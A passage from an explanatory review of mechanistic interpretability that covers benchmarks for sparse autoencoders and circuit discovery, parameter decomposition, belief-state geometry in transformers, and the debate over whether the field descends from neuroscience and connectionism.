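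Other common scores may be little better than reconstruction at measuring whether an SAE has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models while keeping some of the SAE's weights at or near their random starting values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits to the model's knowledge, while normal SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. However, one restricted version was less random than it sounds, because its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of only 0.8 or more with their starting points. A direction could therefore still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any target at right angles to its start.

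### Recovering circuits compiled from programs

Researchers need a network with a known circuit to test methods that look for circuits. They can build one by writing a program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. The compiler Tracr turns the program into transformer weights, so the programmer knows what every part does. *TracrBench* (2024) provides a collection of RASP programs and their compiled transformers, the largest of which has 2.7 million parameters.

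Methods can do very well on networks compiled from programs. In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), a pruning method recovered every neuron of the known circuits for copying a sequence, reversing it and swapping elements. But these networks are tiny and their weights are unusually tidy. The benchmark InterpBench trains a transformer to keep the program's circuit while having weights more like those of an ordinary network. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) goes further and trains a known algorithm into an existing language model.

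In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) ran several common methods on 16 InterpBench-style networks. They treated each network as a graph whose edges are the possible routes between components. A typical true circuit contained 5.7% of the edges. ACDC removes edges one at a time and keeps those that matter to the behaviour. EAP estimates the effect of every edge at once from gradients, and EAP-IG averages these estimates over several points. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches off as much as possible while preserving the behaviour.

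The table gives medians. AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen false one. For the other two columns, each method could return no more edges than the true circuit contains.

| Method | AUROC | Returned edges that were correct | True edges found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.98 | 71% | 56% |
| EAP-IG | 0.98 | 58% | 58% |
| EAP | 0.96 | 60% | 59% |
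| Subnetwork probing (edges) | 0.86 | 50% | 47% |
| Subnetwork probing (components) | 0.85 | 50% | 36% |

Every method missed at least two fifths of the circuit, even though the AUROC scores look excellent. This can happen because false edges far outnumber true ones. In a graph with 1,000 edges, about 57 would be true. If only 5% of the other 943 ranked as high as the true ones, they would add about 47 false edges to the list.

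Preserving behaviour did not guarantee finding the circuit either. The edge version of subnetwork probing preserved the networks' behaviour much better than EAP did, but found fewer of the true edges. Researchers usually have only the behavioural score for a real language model, so they could easily choose the wrong circuit.

### More than one right answer

Some of the "wrong" circuits may also have been valid explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could examine every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or". Many different parts of it could reproduce the whole behaviour without error, and a single part could have several consistent interpretations. They also started from two proposed algorithms and looked for units that matched each algorithm's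 variables under intervention. Both algorithms matched perfectly, each in several places. Even a perfect score on the usual tests therefore didn't single out one explanation.

Knowing the task exactly doesn't settle the algorithm either, as a dispute over networks trained on group operations shows. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining them, such as the numbers on a clock face under addition. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposes that the networks represent each element by a matrix and multiply the matrices. For addition on a clock with $n$ numbers, the matrix for $a$ is a rotation by $2\pi a/n$. Multiplying the rotations for $a$ and $b$ gives the rotation for $a+b$, and each possible answer $c$ then gets the score

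$$2\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(a+b-c)}{n}\right),$$

which is highest when $c$ is correct. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) recreated the experiment for rearrangements of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion, based on dividing the group into equal blocks called cosets. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) followed up both accounts, and also discusses how far interventions can help to evaluate such explanations. The networks had a single hidden layer, and researchers could read every weight.

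### Repairing a broken network

Jonas and Kording took their idea from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in 2002 whether a biologist could fix a radio. Lazebnik held that you understand a system when you can repair it. This test checks only whether the repair works, so it doesn't require choosing between explanations.

*Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could repair deliberately damaged networks. The researchers planted two or three faults in each of 42 trained networks, such as making a layer read its inputs in the wrong order. An agent had 25 minutes and 50 runs of the network to restore the network's performance by editing weights, without gradients and without being told that anyone had changed the network. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra, recovered 80% of the lost performance on average. The next best recovered 49%, and most recovered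 between 10% and 38%.

Most agents located the faults, but they often failed because they undid a correct repair when the score did not improve. The score could barely improve until they had repaired the other faults too. Self-repair causes a similar problem for ablations in language models.

Repair is a demanding test of whether someone can find what matters in a table of weights. Faro and colleagues designed the faults so that shortcuts such as refitting a layer would recover less than half of the loss. But a successful repair doesn't require a full explanation, just as a mechanic can reconnect two swapped cables without knowing what signals they carry.

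### From a known system to an unknown one

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a "lower-bound test" because an SAE that fails on data built to satisfy the linear representation hypothesis is unlikely to work on a real language model. This argument holds if the artificial data are no harder than a real model's activations. Random directions crowded into 100 dimensions may well be harder than the arrangement a trained network learns, so a failure there is weaker evidence against an SAE than a failure on the less crowded benchmark.

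Success is harder to transfer. It shows that a method can work under the conditions of the test, but it applies to a language model only if the model resembles the test system in the ways that affect the method. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found some evidence of this resemblance, since the types of SAE that did well or badly on their data mostly did so on language models too. They also warn that real networks may have properties that nobody has thought to simulate. Given the error rates on circuits, researchers should expect a circuit found in a language model to be incomplete, but they can't use those rates to estimate how much is missing.

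Lindsay raises a different worry, that researchers who know the answer may steer towards it without noticing. A method that works on tidy examples may also find only the kinds of mechanism that people already expect. Lindsay would be more impressed by a method that led to an unexpected account of an unfamiliar network, if new experiments then confirmed that account. The study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku came close to this standard, because its account of the attention heads led the researchers to an input that disrupted those heads.

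## Starting from computation instead of representation

Hinton worked out what the units of his family-tree network encoded by reading their weights. Most researchers in the CNC paradigm instead start from activity, try to work out what a unit, a direction or a population represents, and study the computation later, if at all. Neuroscientists had little choice, since they can rarely measure synapses, but probes and SAEs also analyze only activity.

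### Mechanisms before features

Sharkey and his colleagues want to treat mechanisms, rather than features, as basic. A mechanism is a piece of the weights that plays one role in the network's overall algorithm, and a feature is whatever property of the input activates a particular mechanism. Suppose some of a network's weights store the fact that the sky is blue. Most texts don't call for that fact, so removing those weights shouldn't change the output on those texts. The method relies on the general assumption that a network never needs all its mechanisms at once.

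The definition would settle some questions that SAEs leave open. A feature would have as many dimensions as the mechanism it activates, and the arrangement of features would depend on the mechanisms the network later has to apply to them. Language models would then arrange the weekdays in a circle because later weights do something cyclical with them. This isn't obviously right, because GPT-2 has the circle but can hardly do arithmetic with weekdays. Either it uses the circle for something else or the circle has another cause.

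### Splitting a weight matrix

A weight matrix $W$ turns an incoming activation vector $\mathbf x$ into $W\mathbf x$. Parameter decomposition, in its current form, writes each matrix as a sum of simpler ones:

$$W\approx\sum_c \mathbf U_c\mathbf V_c^{\mathsf T}.$$

Each part has rank one, so all it does is measure how far $\mathbf x$ points along $\mathbf V_c$ and output $\mathbf U_c$ scaled by that amount. There can be more parts than $W$ has rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms that work on features in superposition.

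Infinitely many sets of parts add up to the same matrix, so the method imposes four conditions:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
- As few parts as possible are necessary on any one input.
- Removing the unnecessary parts, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

A matrix with two parts shows what the conditions do. Take

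$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{part 1}}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{part 2}}.$$

Part 1 reads the first input number and part 2 reads the second. The input $(3,0)$ gives $(3,3)$, which comes entirely from part 1, so part 2 is unnecessary. The input $(0,2)$ gives $(2,-2)$, which comes entirely from part 2. An input needs both parts only when both of its numbers are nonzero, as in $(3,2)$.

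One could also split the same matrix by rows:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

These parts add up just as well, but $(3,0)$ now needs both of them. The better split is the one that uses only one part for most inputs. That is the split by columns if most inputs have only one nonzero number, and the split by rows if most look like $(1,1)$ or $(1,-1)$. The "mechanisms" of a network therefore depend on the data as well as the weights.

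Without the third condition, a decomposition could include two parts that cancel each other exactly and incur no penalty for them. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that removed all the supposedly unnecessary parts at once would treat both as unnecessary. Removing only one changes the output, so under the stricter test both are necessary, and including them counts against the decomposition.

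The conditions should also stop the decomposition from splitting features the way SAEs do. Suppose $W$ passes every vector in a plane through unchanged. Parts for the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ already add up to $W$. An SAE might add a third element, $(0.6,\,0.8)$, for the sake of sparsity. A third weight part for this direction would be

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix},$$

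and the sum would no longer equal $W$.

The same arithmetic leads to a serious objection, because two mechanisms may each need the same weights in full. If two computations each need the full value of a weight of 1, their parts have to split that value and neither works alone, so the method has to merge them. If overlaps like this were everywhere, the only valid part would be the whole network. Sharkey wrote that no mechanism can go missing, because the parts must add up to the original, and that at worst the parts aren't as small or simple as they could be. This is true, but it guarantees little if the only valid part is the whole network.

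In the example of the plane, a good reply is that no change to $W$ would block $(0.6,\,0.8)$ while letting the other two directions through, so the weights don't contain a third mechanism. Units with a threshold are a harder case, because the effect of one input depends on what the others have contributed. We need experiments to find out whether the mechanisms in trained networks are separable.

### From attributions to an adversary

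*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original version, which was based on attribution. Each part was a complete set of weights for the whole network, so a mechanism could extend over several layers. The method used gradients to estimate how much each part contributed to an output, kept the $k$ parts with the highest estimates, and trained them to reproduce the output without the rest. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues tested it on toy networks whose mechanisms were thought to be known. One of these was the network with 50 neurons and 100 features. Its performance turned out to depend on an extra linear term, so its mechanisms were less certain than they had seemed.

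The method also had practical problems. Every part took as much memory as the whole network, and the results were good only for a narrow range of settings, including $k$, whose correct value nobody would know in advance for a real model. Gradients are also often a poor guide to the effect of removing a part.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the whole-network parts with rank-one parts of single matrices, which one can group together afterwards. They also replaced the gradients with a direct test of removability. For each input, a small extra network predicts the causal importance $g_c$ of every part, a number from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each part by

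$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with importance 1 always stays at full strength. A part with importance 0 may end up at any strength from nothing to full. Training demands that the output stay the same anyway, while a penalty pushes every $g_c$ towards 0, so a part keeps a high importance only if the output suffers without it. With the matrix above and the input $(3,0)$, the output is $m_1(3,3)$ whatever happens to part 2. Importance therefore settles at 1 for part 1 and 0 for part 2.

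This version found the known mechanisms in all the toy models of the earlier paper, and in two harder ones where the attribution-based method worked poorly. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) then extended it to transformers. Christensen and Smith trained a two-layer model to find an earlier occurrence of a special token and repeat the token that had followed it. The model must first record, at the position after the special token, which token came before, and then look up that position from the final token. The decomposition found one part in each of the query and key matrices, active at the positions where these steps take place. It found 11 parts in the last value matrix, presumably because a single direction can't distinguish 128 possible tokens.

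They also decomposed GPT-2 using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Removing one rank-one slice of the first layer's weights, which was active on "Woods", made "golf" much less likely. For Bryant, they had to remove two slices, one for each of his names. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit affected the link in only one direction. Two sentences are very little evidence, but a check on 100 invented facts suggested that the edits were not just fitted to those examples.

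Random strengths are a weak test when there are thousands of parts, because their effects tend to average out and a combination that would wreck the output almost never comes up. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) added an adversary that uses gradients to search for the most damaging strengths the predicted importances allow. The decomposition has to preserve the output under these strengths as well as random ones.

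They also added a penalty on how often a part is in use, because a rank-one part isn't necessarily simple. Two parts that write in the same direction $\mathbf U$ can merge into $\mathbf U(\mathbf V_1+\mathbf V_2)^{\mathsf T}$, which still has rank one. If the two are never in use together, merging them doesn't change the number of parts in use on each input. The penalty grows as $n\log_2(1+n)$ for a part that is fully important $n$ times in a batch. It totals about 1,332 for two parts used 100 times each and about 1,530 for one merged part used 200 times, so merging them raises the penalty.

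### A small language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, decomposing the roughly 28 million outside the token embeddings. They allowed 38,912 parts for the model's 24 matrices, and about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, 205 parts had some importance at any one token. This is some evidence against the worst case of the overlap objection, in which the method would have returned a few huge parts that were always active.

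The parts reproduced the model's behaviour only approximately. The last column of the table gives the point in training at which the original model predicted text as well as the parts did.

| Parts in use | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unnecessary parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
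| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

So the parts that the method marks as necessary leave out a good deal. Still, the figures compare well with the result for GPT-4's SAE, which recovered about 10% when it replaced the activity of just one layer.

The adversary did more damage. After 20 steps of searching for the worst strengths, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160, by which point the decomposition had clearly failed. So the unnecessary parts can be removed in most combinations but not all. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think perfect robustness is necessarily the right target, but they haven't established how much robustness is enough.

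They compared the parts with transcoders, which are relatives of the SAE that predict a layer's output from its input using a few dictionary elements. When they replaced all four of the model's MLP layers, the weight parts harmed its predictions less than the transcoders did for the same number of active elements, under all three ways of counting them. But they had trained the parts to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer. The advantage disappeared when the objectives matched, though the transcoders did worse when tested on an objective they had not been trained for. An AI judge found the parts about as coherent as ordinary transcoder features, provided it ignored parts with an importance below 0.1.

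The result on feature splitting is much clearer. The number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 while the number available varied eightfold. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all of their available parts, and checks confirmed that the larger ones were splitting features, not finding new ones. A stable count doesn't prove that the parts are the right ones, but it removes one of the main reasons to think a dictionary's contents are an artifact of its size.

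### Attention across several heads

Researchers usually study attention heads one at a time, although nothing forces a network to confine a computation to one head. Weight parts don't have this restriction. Head $h$ compares the current token, with activation $\mathbf x$, with an earlier one, with activation $\mathbf y$, by the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. If one decomposes the matrices that produce these vectors, and leaves out the adjustment for distance, the score is

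$$\sum_{c,c'}(\mathbf V^{Q}_{c}\cdot\mathbf x)\,(\mathbf U^{Q,h}_{c}\cdot\mathbf U^{K,h}_{c'})\,(\mathbf V^{K}_{c'}\cdot\mathbf y).$$

A pair of parts contributes only if the current token activates the query part, the earlier token activates the key part, and the two match in that head.

In the model's second layer, every query and key part spanned more than one head. One head looked like a standard "previous token head", which mostly attends to the token just before. Its behaviour came from a query part and a key part that were active on almost every token. In several heads, these two parts matched most strongly at short distances. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them, while removing any other query part had no visible effect. The same query part also combined with a second key part, for punctuation and line breaks,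 to direct attention to the most recent boundary in the text.

Another query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It responds strongly in "the challenge is enormous" but has little causal importance there. It matters in "there is a problem" because it matches a key part that responds to "there". It also matches a second key part that responds to "it". Someone who recorded only the query part's activity would have labelled it a detector of linking verbs, but its effect depends on earlier words. The matching is fairly crude and sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

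Goodfire, the company where several of the researchers work, emphasises that the method handles attention weights the same way as any others, whereas methods based on activations have had difficulty with attention. As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues also rewrote by hand the part of the model's algorithm involved in predicting emotions, and reported that the change was predictable. This tests their account of the weights better than naming parts does, because an edit based on a wrong account should usually fail. However, they made only one edit, in a very small model.

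### Is it really different from decomposing activations?

Adam Shai doubted that it was. In his reply to Sharkey's post, he replaced "parameter" with "activation" in a passage arguing for parameter decomposition, and the resulting case for "Activation Decomposition" sounded about as convincing. He also suspected that people who call features fundamental already mean representations that the network uses, since they test features with interventions.

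Sharkey answered that he had not called parameter decomposition a new paradigm. It was meant to solve the problems of existing methods, so it was bound to resemble them, but he expected it to make ideas like "feature" and "circuit" less confusing. That expectation is more a hope than an argument. The mechanism-first definition is only as clear as the definition of a mechanism, which depends on how one weights its conditions when they conflict.

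The parts of a weight decomposition have to add up to a fixed set of numbers, the model's weights. A dictionary of activations has no comparable limit and can always grow to fit the data more closely. The steady count of parts in the small language model suggests that limiting the parts in this way works. Goodfire also points out that a decomposition of the weights implies a decomposition of the activations, but that the reverse is less straightforward because finding a feature doesn't directly reveal which weights create or use it.

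A method from September 2026 makes the distinction less sharp. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tie every weight part to an activation feature. A sparse encoder describes the residual stream, much as an SAE does, and each of its features switches one weight part on or off. With $g_c$ equal to 1 or 0, the parts have to reproduce the output of the matrix:

$$W\mathbf x\approx\sum_c g_c\,(\mathbf V_c\cdot\mathbf x)\,\mathbf U_c.$$

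Larger models are manageable because the training signal comes from the matrix itself instead of the model's final output many layers later. Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen 3 8B. They also found parts corresponding to the known steps of a well-studied circuit that completes sentences such as "John and Mary went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

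For the matrix from Gemma 2 2B, an AI judge saw four examples that activated a part and one that didn't belong. It identified the odd one out 62% of the time with the new method and 20% of the time, no better than guessing, with the adversarial one. The comparison may be unfair to the adversarial method, which its inventors designed to decompose a whole model, but it casts doubt on how easily that method will scale.

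However, Cao and colleagues left out the two conditions that were supposed to prevent splitting, because including them had mixed or negative effects. These conditions were that the parts add up to $W$ and that one can remove the unnecessary parts in any combination. In Cao and colleagues' framework, a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition. This supports Shai's doubt, since little separates the two approaches without the requirement that the parts add up to the weights.

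### Predicting the shape of activity

Shai's own work departs from the CNC paradigm in another way. He still studies activity, but he derives its pattern in advance from a theory of optimal prediction, instead of recording the activity first and then describing the patterns.

Shai, Sarah Marzen and colleagues tested this in 2024 in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*. They generated training text from hidden Markov models, which are sources with a hidden state that changes at random and influences the token they emit. One source had three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step it stayed in its current state with probability 0.9, or moved to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emitted the new state's token with probability 0.85, and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

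The best possible predictor keeps track of how likely each hidden state is, given the text so far. These probabilities are its belief state. If $b_i$ is the current probability of state $i$, then after token $x$ the new probabilities are

$$b'_j\propto P(x\mid j)\sum_i b_i\,P(i\to j),$$

scaled to add up to 1. Starting with no information, the formula gives these beliefs:

| Text so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
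|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| AA | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| AB | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| BA | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Plotting the belief for every possible text produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. The theory predicts that a network trained on this source should contain that shape, even though it is trained only to predict the next token.

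The researchers trained a small transformer and fitted a linear map from its final residual stream to the triangle. The predicted fractal appeared, including much of its fine detail, and became sharper as training went on.

An experiment with a second data source showed that the network retains more information than it needs to predict the next token. This source emits two random bits, then their exclusive or, and repeats. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle starts can be in any of 36 belief states, and some of these give the same odds for the next bit but different odds for later ones. For instance, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 before either random bit, but the observer is at a different point in the cycle each time. The network's activations distinguished such states. The researchers found the predicted arrangement only when they combined the activations of all the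 layers, which makes sense because the last layer can discard information that doesn't affect the next token.

Fitting a linear map is still a form of probing, so by itself it doesn't show that the network uses these beliefs. For the three-state source, the last few tokens largely determine the belief, and a network that only kept a weighted record of them might produce a similar fractal. In 2025, Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues examined how a transformer could calculate the beliefs. The formula updates the belief one token at a time, but an attention layer processes all the earlier tokens at once. The researchers adapted the formula to work this way and derived the attention patterns and intermediate shapes that one layer should produce. Trained single-layer transformers matched these predictions closely. This is much stronger evidence than the fractal alone, because it connects the geometry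 to the parts of the network that compute it.

Paul Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained transformers and recurrent networks on sources that no finite set of ordinary hidden states can describe, but that have a compact description in mathematics borrowed from quantum theory. Both kinds of network learned the geometry of the compact description. In 2026, Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sources made of several independent processes. A joint belief about five processes with three states each takes $3^5-1=242$ dimensions, while five separate beliefs take only 10. The joint belief is the tensor product of the separate ones, as in Smolensky's scheme. The transformers learned the separate beliefs and represented them in perpendicular subspaces. Early in training, they did this even when the processes were not quite independent and separating the beliefs made their predictions worse.

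That last result may explain why a network would represent different things separately and add them up, which the linear representation hypothesis assumes. But these sources were all artificial, with hidden states that the researchers had chosen. Nobody knows what the hidden states behind English text would be, so researchers can't yet use the theory to work out what shape to look for in a large language model.

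## The historical record: inheritance, rediscovery or common method

Parameter decomposition and the theory of belief states are departures from the CNC paradigm only if interpretability researchers were already working within it. Sharkey thinks they always were. He argues this mostly from the resemblance between their work and CNC, but his claim is historical, so one can check it against what researchers cited, whom they worked with and what they said they had read.

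### Two waves and a possible third

Sharkey divides the history of the field into "waves", or small paradigms within the larger one. The first lasted from about 2012 to 2021, though he concedes that the starting point is somewhat arbitrary, because Hinton and others were already interpreting the weights of trained networks in 1986. During the first wave, some deep learning researchers doubted that trained networks contained any interesting structure, so finding and documenting some was a contribution in itself. By 2020 the early researchers had made the case that such structure existed, and Olah and colleagues were describing networks as features connected into circuits.

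In this account, polysemantic neurons caused the first crisis. Superposition offered an explanation, which *Toy Models of Superposition* worked out in 2022, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) soon gave researchers a practical way to look for the hidden features. This began the second wave, in which researchers studied directions in activation space more than single neurons.

Sharkey dates the second crisis to 2025. Researchers still had no satisfactory definition of a feature and no consistent account of representations that extend over several layers or attention heads, and SAEs had produced feature splitting and absorption. He thinks Google DeepMind's disappointing results with SAEs in March 2025 finally brought the crisis on. He suggests that parameter decomposition could provide ideas for a third wave, but says it is not yet one.

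Sharkey took part in this history, helping to introduce SAEs and then parameter decomposition. His waves describe the changes in what researchers studied quite well, but the crises are less clear. Goh and colleagues published their catalogue of CLIP's neurons in 2021, supposedly during the first crisis, and simply classed some as polysemantic. Researchers were still developing SAEs, and using them to predict brain activity, in 2026. Sharkey points out that a crisis doesn't require everyone to be unhappy, which is true but makes it hard to tell a crisis from ordinary disagreement.

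The first crisis is a bigger problem for Sharkey's thesis. Neuroscientists had observed mixed selectivity since perhaps 1998, so researchers who had inherited almost the whole CNC paradigm should not have found polysemantic neurons so troubling. Sharkey calls this "a curious deviation" and blames the crisis on a failure to import the idea. But researchers who missed such a widely held idea had probably inherited less than "almost every concept".

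### What would show influence

Scholars who compare old manuscripts look for shared mistakes. Two scribes might independently write the same correct word, but they would rarely make the same odd error unless one copied the other or both copied the same source. The scientific equivalent is an arbitrary detail, such as a name or a mathematical choice, that a second group would be unlikely to choose independently.

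Personal contact is also good evidence of inheritance, as is a citation that explains where a method came from. A citation that only points out a similarity is much weaker evidence, since the researchers may have noticed the similarity after they finished the work. Even a close match proves little if any competent researcher would have thought of the idea.

The table compares the dates. Several of the first uses are uncertain, and the last column gives the best evidence of a connection.

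| Idea or method | Neuroscience or connectionism | Interpretability | Evidence of a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a unit's best stimulus | Hubel and Wiesel, 1959 | Zeiler and Fergus, 2013 | Goh and colleagues compared their neurons with human recordings in 2021 |
| Representational hierarchy | Hubel and Wiesel, 1962 | Zeiler and Fergus, 2013 | Fukushima built Hubel and Wiesel's scheme into an artificial network |
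| Distributed representation | Hinton and colleagues, 1986 | Elhage and colleagues, 2022 | They used Thorpe's 1989 examples to explain their own terms |
| Adding patterns together | Smolensky, 1990 | Elhage and colleagues, 2022 | They pointed to word vectors from 2013 |
| Sparse coding | Olshausen and Field, 1996 | Yun and colleagues, 2021 | Olshausen was one of the 2021 authors |
| More features than dimensions | Perhaps Olshausen and Field, 1997 | Goh, 2016 | The nearest known source is work on word meanings |
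| Neurons that mix variables | Perhaps 1998 | Nguyen and colleagues, 2016 | None clear; the name and the usual explanation both differ |
| Decoding from a whole population | Haxby and colleagues, 2001 | About 2015 | Probes developed within language processing |

### Inheritance with a detour

Sparse coding passes all of these tests. SAEs also use an overcomplete dictionary and the same kind of penalty on activity, and the papers that introduced them to interpretability cite Olshausen and Field. Olshausen commented on a draft of *Towards Monosemanticity*. Trenton Bricken, one of its lead authors, had published a paper on sparse representations with Olshausen five months earlier. During his doctorate, Bricken had also compared a transformer's attention with a model of human memory.

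Even so, the method did not come straight from neuroscience. Researchers in language processing had been applying sparse coding to word vectors since the mid-2010s, and Bricken and colleagues say their work builds on efforts in neuroscience, machine learning and statistics. Their paper's subtitle uses the term "dictionary learning", the usual name in computer science. Interpretability researchers also apply the idea differently, using SAEs to look for a sparse code hidden in the activity of neurons that are not themselves sparse, whereas neuroscientists usually suppose that the neurons themselves produce a sparse code for the input.

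Mechanistic interpretability also clearly inherits from connectionism. Wattenberg and Viégas trace one question, whether a representation has any structure beyond a set of features, to Fodor and Pylyshyn, and before them to Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, an early neural network. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) credits Smolensky with the formal definition of superposition, in the older sense of adding patterns together. But these citations date from 2024 and 2025, when the linear representation hypothesis was already well established, so they show that later researchers knew the older work but not that the hypothesis came from it.

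### Rediscovery

The idea of storing more features than dimensions has a better documented origin, which lies elsewhere. The 2016 source that Sharkey names is an undated post by Gabriel Goh, which Sharkey dated from the site's change history. In the first version of *Toy Models*, Elhage and colleagues presented the hypothesis as a response to polysemantic neurons. A revised version cites earlier work in which Sanjeev Arora and colleagues suggested that the vector for a word with several meanings might be a sum of the vectors for its meanings. Goh then extended this idea to other kinds of vector. The idea therefore came through the study of word meanings, where one would also expect to find a term like "polysemantic".

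That doesn't rule out an indirect debt to Olshausen and Field, since sparse coding was being applied to word vectors at about the same time. But for polysemantic neurons, rediscovery seems the best explanation. Interpretability researchers gave these neurons a new name and accounted for them in nearly the opposite way from the work on mixed selectivity. If they had started from that work, they would probably have kept at least some of its account.

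Hu and colleagues describe a similar repetition on a larger scale. Neuroscientists proposed in the late 1960s and early 1970s that single cells might represent whole objects. They later turned to populations, and then to how a population's activity changes over time. Researchers studying image networks began again with selective units in about 2013, and by 2018 had relearned that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance. They could have skipped some of this if they had absorbed the neuroscientists' experience. But perhaps everyone begins with single units because they are the easiest thing to look at.

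### Common methods

Ablation is the weakest item on Sharkey's list. A commenter on his post, who had a background in neuroscience, objected that turning something up or down is the most basic experiment in nearly every science. Geneticists disable genes and engineers disconnect components, so interpretability researchers would almost certainly have tried ablation even if nobody had ever studied a brain.

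Activation patching is more distinctive, but its documented history doesn't trace it to neuroscience. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) credit its first use on neural networks to two 2020 papers, one by Jesse Vig and colleagues and the other by Atticus Geiger and colleagues. Vig's team adapted causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate step. A popular guide to mechanistic interpretability had credited patching to a 2022 paper, so the field's account of its recent history isn't always reliable either.

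### What the researchers said they knew

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah wrote, "I don't know anything much about actual neuroscience". This is awkward for Sharkey, because Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and led much of the early work. But he knew the outlines of the subject, since the same note compares ablation with optogenetics and discusses the difficulty of mapping the brain's connections.

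The later papers give a similar impression. *Toy Models* has a section on theories of neural coding, but Elhage and colleagues say they had found no established term there for the idea that features are directions, and that this may be due to their own ignorance. In the revised version, they thank Bricken and Manjari Narayan for pointing out related work they had missed. In a 2023 note on distributed representations, Olah calls them a "classic idea" in neuroscience and connectionism. He says people often asked how superposition related to them, and he disclaims comprehensive knowledge of either literature.

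All this suggests that the group read much of the neuroscience after forming its main ideas. But people can inherit an idea without reading the people who first had it. Anyone who learns to train a neural network learns about hidden units, layers and backpropagation, and probably about distributed representations too. Kuhn thought that scientists generally acquire a paradigm this way, from textbooks and standard problems. Olah's remark is therefore much stronger evidence against direct influence from neuroscience than against influence from connectionism.

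### A shared cognitive science

The commenter with the neuroscience background also questioned whether Sharkey's main concepts belong to neuroscience. Most date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when neuroscience, psychology and artificial intelligence were much less separate. Hinton worked for a time in a psychology department, and many leading figures called themselves cognitive scientists. On this view, modern interpretability shares an origin with modern neuroscience rather than descending from it.

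Sharkey can accept most of this, since connectionism is half of his CNC paradigm and was part of cognitive science. But it counts against his claim that interpretability is "spiritually a branch of neuroscience". The commenter suggested that neuroscientists might deserve credit for keeping the ideas alive while computer scientists neglected them, but doubted that many theoretical advances in computational neuroscience between 1990 and 2020 had contributed to interpretability. Sparse coding and representational similarity analysis are clear examples of advances that did contribute, though the latter is a method and not a theory. The list may be incomplete, but two examples are few for thirty years of research.

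The commenter agreed that computational neuroscience would be the best choice if one had to name a single parent field other than machine learning, but called this "a low bar".

### Language processing and machine learning

Saphra and Wiegreffe give machine learning and language processing a much larger role. They distinguish a technical meaning of "mechanistic", which requires causal claims about a model's internals, from a cultural one, which covers whatever a particular community produces. Both meanings go back to computer vision. In 2020 most interpretability research on images used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer. Olah chose the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from these maps, which were drawing increasing criticism.

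In vision, the new approach was a departure from earlier work. But Olah's group turned to language models in 2021, and Saphra and Wiegreffe consider its work there "a direct continuation of the existing field". Researchers in language processing had been training probes, examining attention heads and locating individual neurons since about 2016, and had held a popular workshop on the subject since 2018. They had already argued over whether a successful probe shows that the model uses the information it detects. Barez and colleagues note that by 2015 Andrej Karpathy and colleagues had found a neuron that tracked the length of a line, ten years before the study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

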